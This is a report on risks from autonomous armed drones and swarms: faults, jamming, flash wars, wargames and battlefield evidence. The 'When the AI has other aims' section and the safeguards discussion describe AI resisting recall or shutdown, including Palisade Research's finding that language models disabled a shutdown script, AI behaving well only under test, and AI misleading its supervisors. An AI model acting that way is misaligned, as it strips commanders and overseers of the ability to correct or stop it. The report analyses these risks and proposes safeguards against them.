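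The researchers calculated from these results that a larger swarm would be less reliable. Ten robots needed about 15 minutes to get away from one with dead motors, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the swarm, so forty robots would need almost an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, between four and five of the 40 would fail in that hour. The researchers assumed that the swarm could tolerate only four failures, so its chance of success would be about 50 percent.

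This extrapolates from ten robots following one set of rules. Also, a drone whose motors fail usually falls instead of holding the others back. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that swarms generally cope with failed robots unless too few working ones are left or the others depend on the broken ones. In all these experiments, the faults made robots slow or disorderly, not dangerous. But a partly broken drone that keeps sending false sightings could do an armed swarm more harm than one that drops out.

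### What a proof can show

Engineers can also try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a swarm has a certain property. In one common method, model checking, a computer goes through every state that a model of the system can reach. A field test or simulation, by contrast, covers only one instance of the swarm's behaviour, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can be in ten states, three robots have 1,000 combinations and ten robots have ten billion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking a model close to the robots' real software was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

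Larger swarms need a simpler model, such as one that records only how many robots are searching and how many are returning. The proof then applies to the model, which may differ from the real swarm. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) therefore combines model checking with simulation and trials on real robots. Some faults are easier to test than to model. *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for checking the safety of swarms, gives the example of a faulty wheel.

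*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that verifying each robot separately isn't enough, because the team may behave differently from its members. But some useful properties concern only the individual drone. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a drone's software never arms the warhead after a set time. If this holds for each drone whatever messages it receives, it holds for all the drones in a swarm of 1,000. Engineers can't prove in the same way that an object labelled as a tank is a tank, because nobody can define mathematically what a tank looks like in every picture.

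### When the link fails

Without a link, the operator can't correct any of these faults. A drone that then flies home is fairly harmless, but nobody can stop one that goes on attacking. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) expects the behaviour of armed drones cut off from their swarm or its leader to be a core concern.

Researchers often try to make swarms keep working in such conditions. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes tests in which up to two-thirds of the robots failed, sometimes including the leader, and the rest reorganised to continue the mission. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also tested swarms with failed robots, but describes its tests as representative, not as a guarantee for the worst case. This persistence is useful in a search for survivors, but in an armed swarm it means the attack may continue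 after the swarm has lost its link, its leader or most of its drones.

An army may also cut the link on purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their link during a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then chose and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. Ukraine has not confirmed this. If it happened, the operators chose to give up control and could not have called the drones back had civilians appeared.

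### When an enemy interferes

A swarm is vulnerable to the same jamming, false data and hacking as a single drone, and an enemy can also attack its coordination. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020) points out in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that an enemy can disrupt the messages between drones in a swarm, a weakness that drones don't have if they exchange no messages. One false report may also reach every drone in the swarm.

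The Bordeaux researchers tried a mild form of interference by flying an extra drone at the middle of the flock. The flock turned away or split, then recovered within about six seconds. The intruder could disrupt the flock without sending false messages or breaking into any software because the drones' own rules made them avoid it.

Deception may be harder to notice than jamming, because the operator still seems to be in command while the drones act on false information. A takeover would be worse, but the enemy would have to get past the swarm's checks on who is giving orders. Jamming and false navigation signals are routine in Ukraine, whereas takeovers are rare and hard to confirm. In 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and said it had taken control electronically, but American officials blamed a malfunction. There is no publicly known case of an enemy taking over an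 armed swarm.

### When the AI has other aims

Flocking rules and target-recognition software can't plan to avoid being switched off. A more general AI system could plan an operation and direct the drones. The worry is that such a system might be what researchers call misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which commanders order an autonomous unit to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, they try to recall it, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its objective and keeps defending. The system only has to give its first order more weight than the later one for this to happen, even if it has no will to survive.

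No weapon is known to have resisted being shut down, but there is some evidence that language models can. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models, while working on maths problems, disabled a script that was about to shut them down. A few did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Critics replied that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority, and clearer wording greatly reduced the behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because orders in war are often ambiguous too.

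Misalignment could also be harder to detect than an ordinary flaw, since a capable AI might behave well whenever it recognised a test. But a misaligned AI can misuse weapons only if armed forces give it some authority over them. The Pentagon's new control software, which turns a commander's words into instructions for a mixed fleet, is a modest step towards giving AI that authority. For now, such software is more likely to misunderstand an order than to work against it.

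### Are large armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Any of these failures could do more harm in a larger swarm. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones use face recognition to hunt people down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who created it, argued that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

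Kallenborn tested this claim by asking why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from others. He found three reasons: these weapons can kill very large numbers of people, they can't spare civilians, and they work by unusual means such as disease or radiation. He argues that the first two also apply to a large armed swarm that moves and chooses targets by itself, because there is no fixed limit to its size and its software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The third doesn't, since the drones would normally use ordinary explosives or guns. He doesn't count a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction if people choose its targets. Viveros Álvarez also makes the comparison in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

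In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn supports the point about size by citing Intel, which flew 100 light-show drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. These flights prove that someone can launch thousands of drones, but they don't prove that so many drones can search, coordinate and attack.

Kallenborn raises most of the practical objections himself. Small drones carry little, and their batteries limit how long they can fly. The 500-gram drones near Bordeaux flew for only 15 to 20 minutes at a time. Bad weather can ground drones or blind their cameras. Defenders can use guns, jammers or nets, and one survey counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Larger drones fly farther and carry more, but they cost more and are easier to shoot down. He concludes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and a poorer deterrent than nuclear weapons.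 *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* rates their deterrent value higher, because drones can threaten many more people than other conventional weapons of similar weight. But Kallenborn adds in *Swarming Drones* that swarms need a strong industrial base, which terrorist groups generally lack.

Scharre dismissed the film as "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017). After its makers replied, he wrote that people could agree on what was technically feasible but disagree about how institutions would react, according to CNAS (2018). Much therefore depends on whether governments would build defences in time and keep such drones away from terrorists.

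Kallenborn's point about civilians is weaker than his point about size. Nobody can aim a cloud of gas at soldiers alone, but he accepts that better software, or a mission over open sea, can make a swarm more discriminating. He also warns that a state could use swarms for genocide by having them recognise an ethnic group by appearance. Such a swarm would kill civilians because it could tell people apart. By his account, Israel was the first state to send a drone swarm into battle, in May 2021, but no swarm is known to have killed on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

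### Soldiers who can refuse

A swarm that obeys its commander perfectly can be dangerous too. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Autonomous weapons would remove this restraint. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. His main fear is that a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks democratic governments might also turn such an army on their own people. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports a similar warning from him in March.

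Refusals to obey orders have sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. But a government can often find someone else who will obey. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army crushed the protests in June.

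Amodei considers two ways a country could resist conquest. It could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but powerful AI might find its submarines or attack its warning satellites. The country could also build its own drones, but he thinks this would work only if its AI were comparably powerful. Even then, each government could use its drones against its own citizens, who would have no such AI.

Much of the published criticism concerns Amodei's motives and proposals. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds it strange that Amodei wants to arm democracies against China, since he concedes that the Chinese would probably suffer most from their government's AI. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*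 objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. These criticisms raise doubts about his proposals, but they don't answer the point that drones can't refuse orders.

A more direct objection is that a drone army still needs people to build, charge, load and repair it. The commanders in the OFFSET exercise relied on colleagues for much of this. If one person could look after 100 drones, 10 million drones would need 100,000 people, who could also refuse. But they would work far from the victims and might not know what a mission was for. Ukraine already makes millions of small drones a year, so 10 million drones are easier to imagine than one person controlling them all. Nobody has yet seized power with a swarm, and the argument remains conjecture.

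### Safeguards and how they fail

Designers can limit the harm from many of these failures without knowing which one will occur.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Disarms or lands each drone after a set time | The harm happens sooner, or the clock is wrong |
| Boundary | Confines the drones or their attacks to a marked area | The drones have the wrong position, or civilians enter the area |
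| Automatic shutdown | Makes the drones hold fire, return or land when the operator's signal stops | The signal continues but the drones are acting on false data, or an armed drone lands among people |
| Firing authorisation | Blocks the weapons until an authorised person approves | That person gives a bad order or approves without checking |
| Staggered launch | Sends a few drones first to reveal shared flaws | The flaw appears only later or elsewhere |

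These safeguards work best if they don't depend on the software they are meant to restrain. Near Bordeaux, a drone-show company's flight-control system enforced the boundary separately from the researchers' flocking software, so a fault in the flocking rules would not have switched it off. But both systems relied on the same ground station for the drones' positions, so a wrong position could have misled both. A small battery is a cruder limit, but no software error can extend it unless the drones can recharge by themselves. A boundary is still needed, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in 15 minutes.

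An army can also limit how many drones err together by using different software in different drones. Suppose it divides the 1,000 drones into ten equal groups, each with its own program, and each program fails independently in one mission out of 1,000. About once in 100 missions, 100 drones will err together, but all 1,000 almost never will. The average is still one drone error per mission. But the programs may make the same mistakes if engineers trained them on the same pictures. The army also has to test and update ten programs instead of one.

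A misaligned AI could try to get around any safeguard within its reach, including by misleading the people who supervise it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn suggests keeping firing authorisations off the network. This would help against both hackers and a misaligned AI, but not against a leader who can order engineers to remove the safeguard. Amodei therefore suggests oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. For example, a swarm could need approval to fire from several people who don't answer to the same superior. This would be too slow for drones that defend a ship against missiles, but it could work for drones used inside a country, which seldom need to fire within seconds.

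## Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war by accident?

An army can test its own swarm, but not how it will react to an enemy's. If both sides let software return fire, one machine's mistake could start an exchange that neither government ordered and that ends before anyone can step in. People who worry about this call it a flash war, after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed. Such a clash is plausible wherever two armed forces keep autonomous weapons close together. Turning it into a war would take further decisions, and for now people would make most of them.

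Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms facing each other in a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because the enemy may destroy a swarm that waits. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, it could start the shooting. Altmann and Sauer belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, but people who don't share their wish for a ban also worry about this. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denies that there is an AI arms race but still counts faster warfare and loss of human control among the risks of military competition.

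### How trading programs crashed the market

At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official findings, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A feedback loop followed:

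1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them again.
2. Their trades raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.
3. Other buyers became scarce, and the high-frequency programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
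4. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The investor's sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts, made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours. The program worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for how other programs would respond.

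### A clash near a reef

No flash war between armed forces is publicly known, so people who study the risk rely on invented incidents. Leys constructs five involving the United States in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. In another invented incident, two countries, North and South, each keep ten armed drone boats near a disputed reef, and each has set its boats to defend themselves and one another automatically.

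| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Both navies choose the automatic setting | Commanders, by requiring approval to fire or keeping the boats farther apart |
| 0 seconds | A northern boat swerves around a fishing net and heads for a southern boat 500 metres away at 30 knots | A northern operator who is watching that boat |
| 20 seconds | The boat is now 200 metres away. The southern boat's software labels this a ramming attack and fires | A southern operator, who has had 20 seconds to notice and veto |
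| 21 to 60 seconds | The other northern boats return fire, and the other southern boats join in | Almost nobody, because both sides would have to cease fire within seconds |
| 60 seconds | A southern missile loses its target and hits a northern patrol ship, killing 12 sailors | Nobody, unless the crew can call off the missile |
| 10 minutes | Each headquarters sees data suggesting that the other side attacked first | Officers, by holding back other forces and using a hotline |
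| Hours later | Both governments consider retaliating | Either country's leaders |

People have the best chance of stopping a flash war before it starts or after the first minute. Faster software does little to bring distant weapons into range sooner. A warship 300 nautical miles from the reef needs ten hours to arrive at 30 knots, however quickly its computers react. A flash war is therefore most likely between weapons already within range of each other. It would spread further if governments automated more of the response, for example by letting missile batteries on the coast fire as soon as a ship is hit. The last two rows of the table would then offer little protection.

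Keeping a distance would help even if only one side did it. If the southern boats had stayed two kilometres from the northern ones, the operator would have had about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejected or broke them.

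### No referee in a war

The exchange could stop the crash because it had power over every trader in its market. Altmann and Sauer themselves point out that international politics has no such authority. If one navy orders its boats to cease fire, the other's may keep shooting. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash because they had been made at absurd prices, some at a penny or less and some as high as $100,000, whereas the deaths of 12 sailors can't be reversed.

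Pauses by individual firms made part of the crash worse. When prices plunged, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could check what was happening. So many buyers left at once that some shares briefly had almost none, and as a result some trades went through at a penny. The five-second pause worked better because it applied to everyone who traded those contracts.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs trade with each other all day, while drone boats can spend months near a rival without firing. Weapons also run out of ammunition. A runaway interaction can be slow. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million over several weeks. A person could have stopped this at any time, but nobody was watching the price until one of the sellers noticed it.

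A closer parallel is the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged one of these alarms to be a malfunction and reported it as such. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so people had some time to check. Operators watching two swarms a few hundred metres apart would have far less time.

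### Pressure to strike first

A government might also start a war it didn't want because it was afraid to wait. Suppose a general has 100 aircraft and believes striking first would save 60 of them, while an enemy strike would leave 40. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting saves 100 − 60*p* aircraft on average, so striking first saves more only if *p* is above two-thirds. Now suppose both sides have swarms that can destroy most aircraft on the ground. Striking first would save 90 aircraft, while an enemy strike would leave 10. Waiting now saves 100 − 90*p* on average, so striking first saves more if *p* is above about 11 percent.

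This calculation counts only aircraft and ignores the other losses in a war, which is why generals don't attack whenever it favors attacking. But the enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to expect an attack. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms strengthen the temptation because they are cheap and hard to defend against, and put no soldiers at risk. They also fear for nuclear stability, because even if nobody were confident that a swarm could disable a rival's nuclear forces, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

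Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, studies the same problem in "When Speed Kills". He focuses on the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the weaker human control over them, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Speed that helps a country win sooner can also make it lose sooner. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear-armed governments to automate their first strike.

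Horowitz also gives the case against this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Armed forces want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. On this view, the pressure to take such risks would be greatest on countries with small or vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea. He admits there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

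### When only a machine is lost

Uncrewed weapons may also help keep a crisis from escalating, because governments care less about losing them. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump called off a planned strike on Iran, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, and Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Still, the United States came within minutes of striking Iran over the loss of a drone.

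Two incidents in 2015 allow a better comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether people respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that it was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical. All three crewed-plane teams recommended a military strike, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had no effect, the chance that the three teams favouring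 strikes would be exactly the three crewed-plane teams is 1 in 35.

The discussions also differed. Members of the drone teams joked about sending the enemy a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

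But restraint after a loss can encourage more attacks, so clashes could become more frequent even if each is less likely to grow. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. He also argues that leaders will send machines where they wouldn't risk people. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he predicts more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

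Lin-Greenberg's evidence is compatible with the flash war argument, because his players had time to decide how to respond. In the clash near the reef, software returns fire after the first losses, whether or not anyone was on board. The calming effect would begin only when reports reached headquarters, and by then 12 sailors would be dead.

### A wargame about thinking machines

Yuna Wong and colleagues describe a wargame about this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game set a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

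The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. A gesture meant to deter an enemy could therefore also remove the people who might catch a mistake. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

RAND calls the study exploratory. It is based on a single game, so it can't show how often the same forces would escalate with other players. The organisers of such games also generally have to decide how imaginary weapons behave, and fast, aggressive rules tend to produce fast escalation.

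### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and choose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models, which are now several generations old, showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

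*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games with 329 turns in total, two models led rival nuclear powers and chose their moves at the same time. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more aggressive one. The simulation disclosed the change only to the side that had made the move.

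No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

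These studies test the strategic choices of language models, not the software in a drone. A program that recognises boats can't bluff, threaten or offer a concession. The results matter for the hours after a clash, when leaders might ask a language model for advice, but even then much depends on how people set up the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in such a game. Also, Payne's games always ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play to win.

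### What games can show about real states

Wargames can reveal dangers that planners have overlooked, but they are a poor guide to how likely those dangers are. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than real officers because nothing is at stake. A case from 1969 supports his warning. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but didn't strike. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams recommended strikes in response to four deaths.

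His comparison between drones and crewed aircraft is more reliable than the number of strikes, because both groups of teams played under the same artificial conditions. RAND's game had no comparison group without autonomous weapons. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that combat games are badly suited to questions of deterrence and escalation, because political questions require different information from military ones.

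Armed forces could test the first minute of a clash more directly. A navy could run two copies of its own software against each other in thousands of simulated encounters and count how often a harmless swerve starts a battle. It could then change the firing distance or require approval for the first shot, and count again. The rival's software would still be unknown, but the navy would learn how easily its own boats could start a fight.

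## How much human control is left on today's battlefields?

In most drone attacks at the end of 2026, a person still chooses the target. But software often steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, when the operator may no longer be able to correct or cancel the attack. A few drones, most of them Russian, have probably chosen targets by themselves. Outsiders can rarely be sure, because the same drone can often operate with or without a person choosing the target.

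### Two demonstrations

A 2026 demonstration shows how people and software can divide up an attack. The drone software company Auterion sent five small quadcopters against a working British tank on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg article, reports that the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, marked five points on the tank and pressed a button. Each drone then followed its own patch of pixels, and would have kept following it had the tank moved. The drones flew the last 200 metres without operator control and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

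Auterion's software didn't need to know that the object was a tank, because a person had already decided that. In a test at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January, the software had to work it out. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the developer's own account, describes these steps:

1. The drone's software looks for certain types of military vehicle in the camera picture.
2. It estimates where each vehicle is.
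3. It gives each vehicle a score and ranks them. The score can depend on the vehicle's type, how often the drone has detected it, and how confident the software is.
4. If the drone loses sight of the top-ranked vehicle, it flies to where it last detected it.
5. When it detects the vehicle again, it steers towards it.

People set the limits and started the mission on which a Swedish AI drone chose its own target. A pilot stood by but never took over, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian press summary. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

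| Decision | Auterion in Maryland | Scaleout in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | The operator | People, in advance |
| What types of object to attack | The operator, by looking at the picture | People, in advance |
| Which particular object | The operator | Software |
| When to attack | The operator | Software, after people started the mission |
| Final approach | Software | Software |

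Auterion's drones were therefore semi-autonomous, while the Swedish one was a supervised autonomous weapon. The evidence for the Swedish test is weaker, because it comes mainly from the developer and accounts of the test differ. Scaleout names the aircraft as an Airolit S1 and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets. The press summary describes a BAE Systems drone that dropped explosives on an armoured engineering vehicle, and notes that BAE's press release did not mention a strike. "NATO-backed" is also a loose description. Scaleout had a place in NATO's start-up programme, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, but this doesn't mean NATO approved the test.

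The Swedish method also has a less obvious weakness. The drone works out distance from how large an object looks and how large that type of vehicle really is:

distance = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ width in the picture

If a drone's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3-metre-wide truck that spans 30 pixels in the image is 100 metres away. If the object is actually a 2-metre-wide car, it is about 67 metres away. A drone that estimates distance this way will misjudge the position of a vehicle it mislabels, and could wrongly place it inside the area where attacks are allowed.

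In a Pentagon trial in June, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and a commander had to confirm each target. An official told Bloomberg that some of the drones proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. The official thought the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white Toyota pickups in the desert. The commanders rejected the targets, which the drones might have attacked if they had not needed approval.

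### Why jamming moves decisions on board

Armies let software fly the final approach largely because of jamming. The operator of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its video and steers by radio, and a jammer drowns out the commands with noise. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is far from its operator and close to the jammer, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the drone is 9 kilometres from its operator and 300 metres from a jammer with the same transmitting power, the jammer is 30 times closer and its signal arrives 900 times stronger.

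CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. Even when the link works, commands can take two to three seconds to arrive. In that time, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

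Terminal guidance avoids all of these problems. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. But a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 50 seconds to cover that kilometre. If it loses its link on the way, the operator can't call off the attack, even if a civilian appears.

More powerful jammers can cut the link much earlier, before the operator has seen a target to mark. This creates pressure for autonomous weapons, because the army can then only send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is useless against a moving vehicle, or let it search by itself.

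Armies have other remedies for jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming and keeps the operator in control until impact. The cable adds weight and reduces range and payload. Relay drones and satellite links can also help. Jamming therefore better explains why steering has moved on board than why a drone should choose its own target.

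### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The best public figures come from interviews rather than trials. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and concluded that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is eight drones at 12.5 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes a consistent estimate that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

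The gain is smaller for highly skilled operators, who told CSIS that they succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without such help, so their success rate would only about double. The manufacturers also had an interest in high figures, and users expected a drone only to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target. The figures date from early 2025, and jamming has changed since. A large improvement is still credible because the software takes over where the radio link is most likely to fail.

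### How good is the evidence?

Reports of autonomous attacks rest on four kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | That an armed force has a weapon or used it | Governments boast, deny and accuse |
| Recovered hardware | What the drone could do, and whether anyone could contact it | It may not show what the software did on that flight |
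| Investigation | Whether wreckage, radio records and witnesses agree | Investigators often depend on one side for access |
| Maker's claim | Technical details that few others know | The maker is selling the product |

### Russian drones without antennas

The strongest evidence concerns Russia. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators, who found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

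Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control* reports that people had sent the drone towards the station, but it appeared to choose its final target independently. Experts thought the software might have recognised propane tanks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that they also believe the three deaths were the first that Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

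The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could approve or stop the attack once the drone was in the air, but weaker evidence that the drone chose its target. If someone loaded a picture of that particular station before launch, a person chose the target and the software only found it, but if the software was looking for any fuel tank, the drone made the choice. The evidence is better than in any other case so far because it combines recovered hardware with an investigation, though Ukrainians handled most of it.

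The wreckage that investigators compared came from Molniyas, cheap drones made of foam and plywood. In the usual version, an operator marks a target and the software keeps following it if the link fails. Bondar writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that this software follows contrast and movement without recognising the object. All mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancets.

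The V2U, another Russian drone, may have chosen its own targets before the Molniya did. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of it on 9 June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* says it searches for objects, such as tanks and rocket launchers, that match images loaded before launch. V2Us that the Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. This is strong evidence that the later drones flew without supervision.

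The best-known V2U attack came before this change. On 24 May 2025, a Ukrainian observer reported that seven of the drones had circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the market, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Bondar treats the attack as a sign that the group chose its target itself. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* notes that operators could also fly V2Us by hand through a Ukrainian SIM card, so a person may have picked the market. Bondar acknowledges that the drones' coordination by recognising markings on each other's wings is also an inference.

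Manufacturers' claims deserve the most caution. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised an aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used it in combat. The Lancet's maker says it has hit fast Ukrainian drone boats, but Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such strike thought a person had flown the Lancet all the way.

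### Ukrainian swarms and an unconfirmed test

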